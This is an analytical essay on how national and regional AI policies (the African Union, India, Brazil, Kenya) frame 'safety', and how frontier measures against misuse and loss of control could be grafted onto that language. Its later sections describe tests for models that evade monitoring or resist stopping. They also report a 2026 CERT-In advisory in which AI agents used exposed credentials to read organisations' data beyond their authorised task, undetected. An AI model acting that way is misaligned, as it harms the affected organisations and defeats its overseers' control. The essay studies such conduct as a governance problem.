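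One of the 19 areas is "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". *Safety Accuracy and Reliability Thematic Area Narrative* (Adams and Stone, 2025) defines safety in general as being protected from danger or injury, or being unlikely to cause it. For AI, it concentrates on technical solutions that make systems work safely and reliably, without causing new harms or making existing risks worse. An accurate system gives correct results. Reliability is the probability that a system works properly over a given period and produces consistent, reproducible results.

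They then narrow the area further. It measures what a country has done to make AI safer by committing to accuracy and reliability. Three kinds of evidence count:

- government frameworks, which can be laws, policies, drafts or guidance
- government actions, such as setting up a working group or an oversight body
- the work of non-state actors, including companies, universities, unions and campaign groups

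Their worked example is Japan. For a framework, they cite guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety, which the industry ministry and other agencies published in March 2021. For government action, they cite two Japanese bodies' work on industrial and international AI standards. For a non-state actor, they cite Fujitsu, which set up an AI ethics and governance office in 2022. All three are useful, but none concerns mass-casualty misuse or loss of control.

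A country could therefore do well in this area with no frontier provision. It is less certain whether a frontier provision would count. Adams and Stone refer to the OECD's principle on safety, including its wording on foreseeable misuse, so a researcher could argue for counting a law against AI-assisted weapons. The guidelines for factories would count without any such argument.

The threshold for evidence was also low. Kenya's framework counted, although it was a digital masterplan that calls for a future national AI plan to ensure safe and secure systems. Even so, only 11 of the 41 African countries in the Index had any evidence in this area, the 26.8% that Segun and colleagues reported, and only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds. Africa had the lowest average score of any region. Segun and colleagues also mention a policy that Ghana was still developing and a report by Morocco's human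 rights council.

In the other 30 countries, the researchers found nothing. This weakens the idea that other kinds of safety had crowded out frontier safety, because most of Africa had hardly any product safety policy for AI.

Timing also explains much of the gap. According to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), the evidence covers the two years to 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened. Few governments anywhere had a frontier policy by then. That explanation does not apply to the second edition, which the Center released on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*.

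| | First edition (2024) | Second edition (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 138, including 41 in Africa | 135, including 39 in Africa |
| Period of the evidence | November 2021 to November 2023 | November 2023 to September 2025 |
| Structure | 19 areas in three dimensions | Five dimensions |
| Place of safety | "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability", one of the 19 areas | "Trust and Safety", one of the five dimensions |

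The Global Center on AI Governance's launch announcement, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, reports that AI safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of governance. The Center considers this only partly good news, because much of the work concerns technical safeguards while harms to people get too little attention. Its researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries, but only 49 countries had frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence. The growth in technical safeguards might encourage a frontier researcher, but the announcement does not define "AI safety and security", so the safeguards could address frontier risk or could just be accuracy tests.

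Brazil scored 63.3 out of 100 on the Index and Chile 61.91, both well ahead of the United States at 53.34, although neither Brazil nor Chile had passed its AI bill. The scores make sense because the Index is about protecting rights, and both countries have worked hard on that. But a minister who read the Index as a ranking of frontier AI safety would be badly misled.

Nigeria came first in Africa and 38th in the world. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* attributes this to the country's work on AI literacy and children's rights. India was not among the top five in Asia. Its Guidelines came out five weeks after the evidence period ended, so their passage on loss of control could not have helped its ranking.

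A score can include frontier risk. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which also assesses countries, names existential risks in its introduction alongside privacy breaches and malicious use. This weakens the claim that measurement necessarily follows the product-and-rights meaning. There is also no sign that any government dropped a frontier measure because the Global Index on Responsible AI would ignore it. The effect is more likely to be gradual, as officials who want a better score find out what counts and do more of it.

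### A codebook without a frontier entry

Researchers who compare policies face the same problem as those who score them. For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and territories and found 95 with a national AI strategy. They analysed 74 national strategies publicly available in English, along with regional strategies from the African Union, the European Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They built a codebook from the goals, approaches and principles that recurred in these documents, then reread each document and recorded which entries appeared in it.

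"Safe and Responsible AI" is one of ten entries under the principle of "Ethical AI Use", together with privacy, transparency, human dignity and reliability. Safety appears in two other entries: "Ensure Safety and Security", under human-centred AI, and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks", under regulation. All three entries combine safety with another idea. There is no entry for catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

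Because the entries came from the documents, the lack of entries for these risks could mean that hardly any strategy discussed them, or that some did and the coders filed the passages under something else. A paragraph on loss of control would fit "Safe and Responsible AI" well enough, and readers of the results wouldn't know it was there. Faveri and Bhasin suggest adding AI safety frameworks to future codebooks, which would help if the new entry distinguished the two meanings. They also left out strategies in Spanish, including Chile's, so their results are a poor guide to Latin America.

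Ethical use of AI appears as a principle in 68 of the 74 strategies they reviewed, but human rights appear as a goal in only 23, which complicates the idea that rights have taken over the word "safety". Fewer than 35 mention human dignity, and the same is true of diversity and inclusion. The ethical language is thin in almost all of them, so a government that uses "responsible" for everything may be doing little about discrimination either.

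Faveri and Bhasin also found that, of the three regions, Africa had the closest match between national strategies and the regional one. They suggest that governments with little capacity of their own use the African Union's text as a template. If they are right, its definition of "safe and secure" could end up in many national documents. But some African strategies are older than the African Union's, and similarity alone doesn't show who copied whom.

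### What African governments talk about

Iluobe and Selvan collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that the African Union and ten African governments issued between 2023 and 2026. They also assessed the strategies or policy frameworks of the African Union and 13 countries, though their introduction gives the number as 12. They read every document in full and rated it by hand, because the collection was too small and too varied for software to sort reliably.

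Each strategy was rated on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and the detail of its plans. Iluobe and Selvan sorted the speakers into "Development Champions", who mostly promise growth, "Governance Advocates", who stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers", who do some of each.

Every strategy was rated high on development. Nigeria's and Morocco's were also rated high on safety, while those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania were rated low. When governments raised safety, they overwhelmingly meant near-term problems: disinformation, data privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs.

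The safety column measures the prominence of "ethical, governance, and risk-management concerns", so a high rating does not indicate interest in frontier risk. Iluobe and Selvan call near-term harms from existing systems "proximate" and longer-term ones "structural". Structural risks include advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare, which is close to loss of control. They also include the concentration of power in a few companies and the weakening of democratic accountability. Neither group includes the misuse of AI to cause mass casualties.

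A government could therefore score points for structural safety by expressing concern about its dependence on foreign cloud providers, while a plan to prevent AI-assisted epidemics would be hard to classify. Iluobe and Selvan are not hostile to frontier safety, as they thank participants at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. Even people who want to keep the frontier meaning separate struggle to create categories that do this.

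The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers only occasions when AI was the main subject, and some material had to be left out because of language. Governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can deliver. The countries in the sample are among the most active on the continent, since most African states had no strategy. The description of the method doesn't mention any check on whether a second reader would have given the same ratings.

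Their conclusion also goes further than their evidence. They write that structural risks are "seemingly given no attention at all" in existing frameworks, but in their findings these risks receive "little attention", and the African Union's strategy does mention existential risks. They also report that Morocco has done more than any other African country to emphasise the risks of advanced AI. The finding that near-term harms dominate is still convincing, because the difference is large and matches what the texts contain, but it does not explain why those harms dominate.

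### Money, developers and priorities

Lack of money is the obvious rival explanation. Iluobe and Selvan quote the businessman Tony Elumelu, who has argued that Africa should not even be talking about AI while people lack electricity. Frontier testing is expensive, and Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. Segun and colleagues point out that a shortage of computing power makes it difficult for African groups to run complex automated tests of frontier models.

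This explains why a laboratory is missing much better than it explains why a policy document leaves out a risk. The African Union could have added biological weapons to its list of threats without spending anything. The vocabulary argument is most useful for omissions like this one, where money was no obstacle and nobody gave a reason for leaving the risk out.

Iluobe and Selvan argue against the idea that safety is a luxury for later, partly because disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening. That is a good reason to spend money on those problems now, but it is little help to the adviser, whose problem has not happened yet.

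The lack of domestic frontier developers is another plausible cause. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. A government with no developer to inspect has little reason to write inspection rules. But the same governments address bias and privacy in systems that contain foreign models by regulating the local banks or hospitals that use them. The lack of developers explains why the policies place few duties on developers, but not why they leave out the risk itself, since a pathogen made with a foreign model's help could still harm people in these countries.

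The European Union spread the phrase "trustworthy AI" and still produced a code of practice that covers loss of control. It had a large market, experienced regulators and money, which suggests that these matter more than vocabulary.

Some governments may have other priorities. Iluobe and Selvan open with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI". If a leader who believes that leaves frontier risk out of a strategy, the omission is deliberate, and the vocabulary reflects that decision rather than causing it. Kenya may be a similar case. Its government signed at all four summits and takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, so it has had plenty of exposure to the frontier meaning of AI safety. Yet the governance challenges that Iluobe and Selvan single out in its strategy are data colonialism, job losses and the power of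 platforms.

A deliberate choice should leave some trace, such as a stated reason or a rejected amendment. India's committee gave a reason when it judged a separate AI law unnecessary, citing the current assessment of risks. The African Union left no such trace when it omitted chemical and biological weapons.

### Harms that frontier tests miss

Some African researchers see the opposite problem. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, accepts that worries about biological attacks and systems beyond human control are legitimate, but objects that they dominate the international agenda, so the word "safety" hides everything else. She works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, so the adviser would meet views like hers in a drafting session.

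Orembo distinguishes model risks, which come from what a model can do, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions use it on people. Her examples of the latter include a credit score that shuts informal workers out of finance and a welfare system with no appeal. A model can pass every frontier test and still cause these harms. She cites the United Nations scientific panel on AI, which described machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides". The tests rarely include the languages in which such mistakes happen.

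She also argues that common safety measures depend on the institutions around them. A company's published report admitting that its system fails for some users is useful where journalists read it, regulators can demand changes and courts can award damages. Where these institutions are weak, the report may change nothing. This applies to frontier safety too, since a developer's published test results are much less useful to a government that has nobody to check them.

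All this is persuasive, and it is the reverse of the pension chatbot case, where the chatbot passed every product test but nobody examined the model. It shows that each meaning of "safety" can hide the harms covered by the other, and that we learn little about one from a test designed for the other. But it doesn't refute the claim that frontier risk goes missing from African policy texts.

Orembo adds to the difficulty when she calls deployment risks "existential" because of the slow violence they do. Her moral point is fair, since losing access to credit or medicine can ruin a life. But "existential risk" is one of the few phrases that still separate human extinction from other harms. If it comes to cover credit scoring as well, the adviser will need another name for her subject.

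### Ng's laptop

In February 2025, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued in his newsletter, The Batch, for replacing the term "AI safety" with "responsible AI". He compared AI to a laptop, whose safety depends on what someone does with it. In his view, talk of AI safety directs attention to the technology, when the harm comes from its applications. He thinks "responsible AI" reminds people that they must answer for what they build and how they use it.

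This would make absorption a deliberate policy rather than an accident. It also gives the adviser some unexpected support, because Ng's case depends on words shaping how people think about a problem. He and the critics of absorption expect much the same effect from the vocabulary but disagree about whether it would be good.

Ng allows for exceptions, noting that an aeroplane can be unsafe even with a skilled pilot if the danger is in how it was built. The disagreement is then about whether a frontier model is more like the laptop or the aeroplane.

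The laptop is a fair comparison for the pension chatbot. It works less well for a model that could help a novice culture a virus, because the developer's choices in training and safeguards determine how much help a malicious user gets. It works worst for the agents in the British evaluation of July 2026. No user had chosen to direct them at real organisations, so at least part of the danger must have come from how the developer built the model or how the evaluators set it up. The agents are therefore closer to the aeroplane by Ng's own test.

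## Does the vocabulary give frontier arguments a place to attach?

An adviser who can't get loss of control of AI into a national strategy under its own name might still get it in as part of something the government already wants. *How Ideas Spread*, a 2004 paper by the political scientist Amitav Acharya, offers a theory of why that can work. Its cases are about regional security in Southeast Asia, but the theory applies to any idea from abroad whose advocates must persuade people who have their own rules.

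### Norm localisation

A norm is a shared standard of behaviour, such as the rule that states should not use chemical weapons. Many scholars had treated the spread of norms as a kind of teaching, in which campaigners bring a universal rule to governments that lack it. Others asked whether a foreign norm happened to match the local culture. Acharya thought both approaches neglected the work local people do to make a foreign idea fit. He calls this work localisation, the "active construction" of foreign ideas by local actors until they have "significant congruence with local beliefs and practices".

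Grafting means attaching a new norm to an older one on the same subject, as campaigners against chemical weapons did when they appealed to an existing norm against poison. Local actors also prune foreign norms, removing the parts that don't fit, usually to strengthen institutions they already have. Early Southeast Asian rulers borrowed the Hindu idea of a universal sovereign because it increased their authority, but they kept the older local belief in a ruler's innate spiritual energy.

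Acharya gives four conditions under which localisation is likely to progress:

1. The existing rules are still legitimate, but people have found some of them inadequate for a new problem.
2. Credible local people argue for the new norm, and their audience does not see them as "stooges" of outsiders. It helps if the society considers itself unique.
3. The new norm has something in common with an existing one, and adds to the existing rules instead of replacing them.
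4. The borrowing lets some local norms gain recognition abroad.

His main case began in the late 1980s, when the Soviet Union, Canada and Australia each proposed a security organisation for Asia and the Pacific. The proposals followed a European model, with binding obligations and intrusive checks on military activity. The members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, feared for their tradition of informal cooperation. A network of Southeast Asian research institutes then took up the idea and made it look like a local initiative. It kept the principle that rivals should belong to the same organisation but dropped the legal obligations. The resulting ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994, with voluntary measures, no inspections and no secretariat. China and the United States both joined, though neither had supported the idea at first.

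A later proposal was much less successful than the security forum. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, wanted ASEAN to help with members' domestic problems if these affected the region. That would have weakened non-interference, ASEAN's most important norm. The proposal suited powerful countries better than the forum had, but it led only to some weak policy instruments.

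Applied to AI, the theory predicts that governments will accept a frontier measure that extends a duty they already recognise, and resist one that would replace a principle they consider their own. India's principle is to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology, and the African Union's is that Africans should direct AI development. The theory also predicts that governments will drop binding duties and inspection by outsiders first.

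India's Guidelines look like a case of localisation. A paper from CeRAI, the IIT Madras centre that Balaraman Ravindran leads, was circulating by May 2025, before his committee began drafting the Guidelines. It listed "loss of control" among the factors for classifying AI risks, along with malicious use, discrimination, systemic risks and threats to national security. Ravindran could therefore be the sort of credible insider that Acharya describes, although this is an inference and the list may have an earlier source. In the same passage, the centre asked for a classification based on incidents of harm specific to India, and that demand for evidence makes loss of control hard to act on.

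The theory is hard to disprove because almost any partial acceptance of an idea can count as localisation. It is more useful as a guide to what an adviser should look for, starting with phrases onto which a new idea could be grafted.

### Six attachment points

Many of the policy texts promise human oversight, or "meaningful control" in the Press Information Bureau's summary of India's Guidelines. This promise can be kept only if people are able to oversee the system, so a regulator could ask for evidence that they are. For example, evaluators could test whether a model behaves differently when it has signs that nobody is watching. But human oversight doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because someone who gets a model to help with a weapon has full control of it.

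Robustness means that a system keeps working under difficult conditions, including when someone tries to disrupt it. A robustness requirement could justify adversarial tests, in local languages as well as English, in which testers try to persuade a model to give dangerous help. Under India's principle on safety and resilience, systems should also detect anomalies, which could justify monitoring a model after release. However, robustness does not cover the dangerous ability itself. A model can be both extremely robust and very good at virology, and if its developer gave it no safeguards, testers have no safeguards to test.

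The OECD's 2024 wording on overriding and decommissioning systems could support a shutdown drill. An operator would order an agent to stop in the middle of a task, then check that it and any agents it had started had stopped. A government could also require each foreign developer to name someone who can suspend the service in that country at any hour. Neither measure would help before the system was in use, or against copies of a model with published weights.

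"Systemic risk", as Brazil's senators use it, is the only one of the six terms that applies to general-purpose models as such. It could support testing models before release for dangerous abilities, including help with pathogens, but it has no threshold for severity.

Incident reporting could support a requirement that developers disclose cases in which a model acted outside its instructions, even if nobody was harmed. India already requires cyber incidents to be reported within six hours to CERT-In, its computer emergency team, and could extend the rule to these cases. The current rule is of little use when the victim doesn't notice the incident, and it doesn't cover a conversation with a model about culturing a virus, because that isn't a cyber incident.

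The African Union, India's committee and Brazil's legislators all single out critical infrastructure. Their shared focus could support a rule that nobody may connect a model to a power grid or payment system until evaluators have tested the model for loss of control. The operator could then extend the model's permissions in stages. The rule would not cover dangers that don't involve infrastructure, such as someone using a model to help make nerve agents.

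Of these six, only robustness and systemic risk clearly cover someone who wants a model's help making a weapon. The other four are mainly about what a system does. The vocabulary therefore offers more terms for arguments about loss of control than for arguments about mass-casualty misuse, which is surprising, because misuse is much easier to explain to a minister. The drafters were probably thinking of machines that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, rather than machines that answer malicious questions.

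### One proposal, redrafted three times

A frontier researcher might put a proposal like this to a government:

> Before a developer offers a general-purpose model in the country, independent evaluators must test whether the model acts outside its operator's control, for instance by evading monitoring or resisting an order to stop. The developer must give the regulator the results and may not offer the model if they show a serious risk of catastrophic harm.

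The three redrafts below are the author's own analysis. They borrow phrases from the policy texts, but they do not come from any government.

In the terms of the African Union's strategy, the proposal could read:

> Member States should adopt innovative and agile rules for advanced and complex AI systems. Before anyone introduces a novel, large-scale AI system in Africa, the regional ethics board should review evidence that the system will not enter other systems without authorisation, and that its operators can notice, isolate and resolve any breach in good time.

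In the strategy's definition of safety, the intruder is a person who breaks into an AI system, but here the intruder is an AI system that breaks into someone else's system. An official could accept this change without adopting a new theory of AI, and the review still happens before deployment.

The redraft drops the test of whether a system resists being stopped. A model that ignored its operator without entering another system would cause no "breach". The redraft also omits catastrophic harm, because the strategy's definition has no wording for it. A developer in California would have no duty to act, since the strategy does not bind even the AU's own members.

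In the terms of India's Guidelines, the proposal could read:

> Humans should, as far as possible, have final control over AI systems. The AI Safety Institute should therefore develop a test of whether AI agents stay within defined bounds and stop when told to. Sector regulators should require companies to pass this test before using an agent in a sensitive sector involving critical infrastructure. They should encourage other companies to use the test and publish the results.

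This is the closest of the three to the original wording. An adviser could also cite the Press Information Bureau, which wrote in December 2025 that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But the test now applies to the company that uses the model rather than to the model itself. A bank would test its own assistant, which leaves the same gap as in the pension example. The foreign developer would have to cooperate only if its contract with the bank required it. If the developer sold the model directly to the public, no sector regulator would have an obvious reason to ask for the test.

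In the terms of Brazil's bill, the proposal could read:

> Before making a general-purpose AI system with systemic risk available in Brazil, its developer shall assess and document the system's possible unforeseen effects, including those that arise when it acts outside its operator's instructions. If these effects could have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights, the developer shall take measures to ensure the system's *segurança*. The competent authority may require an independent assessment.

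In this version, the model's developer still has a legal duty to meet before the model reaches the market, but the independent evaluator is now optional. The focus on severe harm is mostly lost, because the bill's wording covers both an epidemic and a chatbot that insults someone. This version also depends on a bill that the Chamber has yet to pass, and the bill's application to developers abroad remains unsettled.

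| Part of the proposal | African Union | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for acting outside control | Unauthorised access only | Kept, but for the product | Kept, as the developer's own assessment |
| Severity | Lost | Lost | Mostly lost |
| Action before deployment | Kept, as a recommendation | Kept in sensitive sectors | Kept |
| Duty on a foreign developer | Lost | Only through a customer's contract | Kept, if the law applies abroad |
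| Ban on a model that fails | Lost | Only for use in sensitive sectors | Left to the regulator's powers |

Every version conveys severity poorly, but an adviser could recover some of it by adding "giving priority to effects that nobody could reverse". That would rank an epidemic, or a model copying itself beyond recall, above an insulting chatbot. The idea already has local precedent, since UNESCO's member states agreed on a special rule for decisions with irreversible effects, and UNESCO helped the AU with its strategy.

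### Attempts to make the case in local terms

Several researchers have tried to bring frontier safety and the concerns of the Global South together, in quite different ways. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence whether highly capable AI causes a global catastrophe, although most research on governing that risk had focused on the United States, China and Europe.

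The argument's first three claims are technical. Developers might train dangerous models on supercomputers or in rented data centres in these countries, whose governments would then have a say over the training. Local groups might take a powerful model with published weights and make it riskier by training it further. And some developers rely on workers in these countries for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. The fourth claim is diplomatic and draws on these countries' role in making and using international rules on subjects such as climate change and patents.

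These points concern levers that are missing from the trustworthy-AI vocabulary. A government that licenses data centres could attach conditions to the licence, whatever its AI strategy says about safety. But all this assumes that the reader already takes the risk seriously. Abungu and colleagues say they will not repeat the argument for how AI could cause a catastrophe. A sceptical minister would learn that India could influence the outcome, but not why doing so should come before jobs or electricity.

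A government's decision is hard to trace to a particular paper. African, Latin American and Asian governments were among those that agreed on a detailed description of frontier risk in the ministers' statement at Seoul in May 2024. This fits the diplomatic claim, but it isn't evidence that any of them had read the paper.

Wiaterek and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the 2023 paper, start from development, which governments in these countries say they want. They warn that AI could greatly increase losses from cybercrime. Their best example is the 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which cost around 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. They also cite an estimate that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of their GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion. Those two figures cannot both be right, because Africa's GDP is in the trillions of dollars, and an official who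 noticed the error might stop reading.

The other examples concern trust and local conditions. Kenyans adopted the mobile payment service M-PESA partly because its security and institutional backing reassured them. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never operated. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, treats safety as part of helping a country acquire nuclear technology. The nuclear comparison suits frontier AI fairly well, since a failure could be very large and could start in a product that had worked for years. M-PESA is a weaker comparison because its security protects customers' money, so a minister persuaded by it might well commission better consumer protection.

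They wanted the New Delhi summit to renew attention to the risks of advanced AI, and the summit's declaration gives a rough indication of how far they succeeded. Its line about secure, trustworthy and robust AI is close to their argument that safety enables development, and 91 countries and organisations found that acceptable. But the text never mentions risk, which was supposed to be the reason for the argument. They may have had no influence on the text either way, since the OECD's 2019 principles had already linked trust to adoption.

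In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) introduces a set of Brookings commentaries in which six contributors examine AI safety from Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, Oceania and the Caribbean. She defines AI safety to include alignment and existential threats but, much as in her webinar, objects to the attention that "speculative existential risks" receive. She wants benchmarks based on exams such as Brazil's national secondary school exam and the West African school certificate, instead of tests that assume American knowledge.

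The Brookings series makes AI safety a local subject, which may bring in people who would never attend a conference on frontier risk, but it mostly localises the product-and-rights meaning. A government could adopt all of Okolo's recommendations without testing a model for dangerous abilities. The series still left room for frontier work, since the contributor on Africa, Grace Chege, came from the ILINA Program, which trains African AI safety researchers and whose researchers also wrote the 2023 paper. Segun and colleagues' African agenda similarly combines frontier risks with local harms. These overlaps suggest that, at least in Africa, a few people are doing most of the work of translating frontier arguments into local terms.

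### How India answered the warnings of 2026

Events in 2026 tested the attachment argument. In April, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from general release. From July onwards, several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. India's government had to respond to both, so the words it chose show which part of its vocabulary was useful in practice.

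The finance ministry acted early, when finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman called in the banks and described the risks as "unprecedented", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* (2026). The ministry asked for "very high vigilance, preparedness and coordination". Singh, in *Why Indian govt is warning banks against Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*, reports that it told banks to secure their computer systems, customers' data and money. A senior finance ministry official called Mythos "a threat and opportunity" for financial technology, as quoted in The Telegraph India's *India reviews Anthropic Mythos AI risks as banks and regulators stay alert*. These statements use the vocabulary of bank security and little of the vocabulary of "safe and trusted AI".

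On 26 April CERT-In issued an advisory that it rated high-severity, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). The advisory used the term "frontier AI" and warned that such models could "lower the barrier to entry for malicious cyber actors", as quoted in Business Standard's *Cert-In warns of Claude Mythos disruptions, issues guidelines for companies*. This applies to hacking the same reasoning that underlies the worry about mass-casualty misuse. The advice, however, was for potential victims. It told companies to assume that attackers could exploit a critical weakness within hours, to divide their networks into isolated segments and to train their staff.

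The next steps also treated the model as a threat for companies to prepare for, and placed no demands on its developer. A 38-page blueprint from CERT-In (2026), dated 25 May, covers subjects such as reducing exposure, supply-chain security and incident response. The Reserve Bank told banks to assess the threat from Mythos by 30 June (Kawale and Panda, 2026, *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30*). Its deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the central bank was fully equipped to handle such threats (Free Press Journal, *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*).

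That changed on 15 October, when CERT-In published a warning rated "critical" in its *Advisories*. Several AI companies had told the agency that their models had accessed the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The models used exposed credentials to read business records, including personal data, and in the agency's words "exceeded their assigned task authorization". None of the organisations had detected the access, and each learned of it only because the developer disclosed it after an internal review.

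This is loss of control under a different name. It matches "deviation", the mildest level on Stix and colleagues' scale. The advisory also covers criminals who used publicly available AI agents to attack Indian companies, cutting the time from first access to final damage from days to a few hours. Because it groups both kinds of case under "unauthorized access", CERT-In could treat an agent that exceeded its instructions as another intruder, much as the AU redraft does.

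The advice to developers went further than anything in the Guidelines. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that the agency advised AI laboratories to block network access by default during evaluations, use fake credentials, monitor their agents in real time, and promptly notify CERT-In and the affected organisation if an agent touches a real system. An Indian government body was able to advise frontier developers on how to run tests before release without settling what "safe and trusted" meant.

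CERT-In's description of the root weaknesses as "conventional" is useful to a company that left a password in its public code, but it leaves out why an agent would go beyond its task. An exposed password only explains how the agent got in. The outside reaction narrowed the subject further. Three of the four executives quoted in Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) work for cybersecurity companies, and they mostly recommend better monitoring and access controls, which such companies sell. The fourth, Atul Arya of Blackstraw, came closest to recommending a frontier measure when he called for a human in the loop for "anything consequential or irreversible".

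The agency also obtained access to Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. Its staff used the model in an isolated environment to look for weaknesses in software. This is different from testing the model itself, but it shows that an Indian public body, in this case the computer emergency team rather than the AI Safety Institute, can get access to a restricted frontier model.

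India's response therefore supports the attachment argument, with a correction. India quickly fitted frontier risk into existing policy, but it did so through cybersecurity, where it already had an agency, a reporting duty and an audience of worried banks. The newer vocabulary of trust played little visible part, although eight days after the October advisory the technology minister was calling for human control over AI and a way to stop it. The response also fits Acharya's theory, in which a security crisis is one of the things that make governments look for new norms. A simpler explanation is that the cyber agency dealt with the threat because it was a cyber threat.

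Either way, the result does not apply to biological weapons, which CERT-In has neither the duty nor the staff to consider. It also comes from one country with an experienced cyber agency. A government in Africa or Latin America might have used different words, or had nobody to issue an advisory.

### The price of agreement

An adviser who translates a proposal into local policy terms may win agreement to something weaker. ASEAN's members accepted a security forum only after its local supporters had removed the inspections, and governments could similarly accept an AI test only without an independent evaluator. The weaker version can even do harm, because a ministry that has endorsed a voluntary test may believe it has dealt with loss of control, and it will tell the next adviser that the government already has a policy on that.

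Acharya still counts the forum as a success, because it gave the region its first permanent security organisation and brought in powers that had opposed one. He also thinks localisation can lead to deeper change once people are used to the norm, though he does not promise it. That process is slow, while capable models are arriving every few months. A government that takes a decade to make a voluntary test compulsory will have missed many of the models it wanted to examine.

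But the alternative to a weak measure may be no measure. Surin Pitsuwan asked ASEAN to loosen its most important norm and got very little. Weak measures can also grow. CERT-In advised only the potential victims in April, but by October it was advising developers too. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* say that as the industry matures, "some baseline measures may be converted into mandatory requirements". That isn't guaranteed, but an official who wants mandatory requirements can quote the sentence to argue for them.

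Acharya writes that pruning should leave a norm's core attributes intact, so it matters which part of the proposed test the adviser gives up. The core of the test is that someone examines the model itself, before the public can use it, for behaviour its operator did not ask for. The adviser can give up legal force at first, because a legislature can later change "should" to "must".

By that standard, the Brazilian redraft is the best of the three. The African one is weak but fixable, since it has the ethics board review the system before anyone introduces it. The Indian redraft sounds closest to the original but would be the hardest to fix, because it calls for testing the product rather than the model. An adviser in Delhi would do better to start from CERT-In's recommendations, which already address the companies that train the models, and ask those companies to submit their test results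 along with their incident reports.
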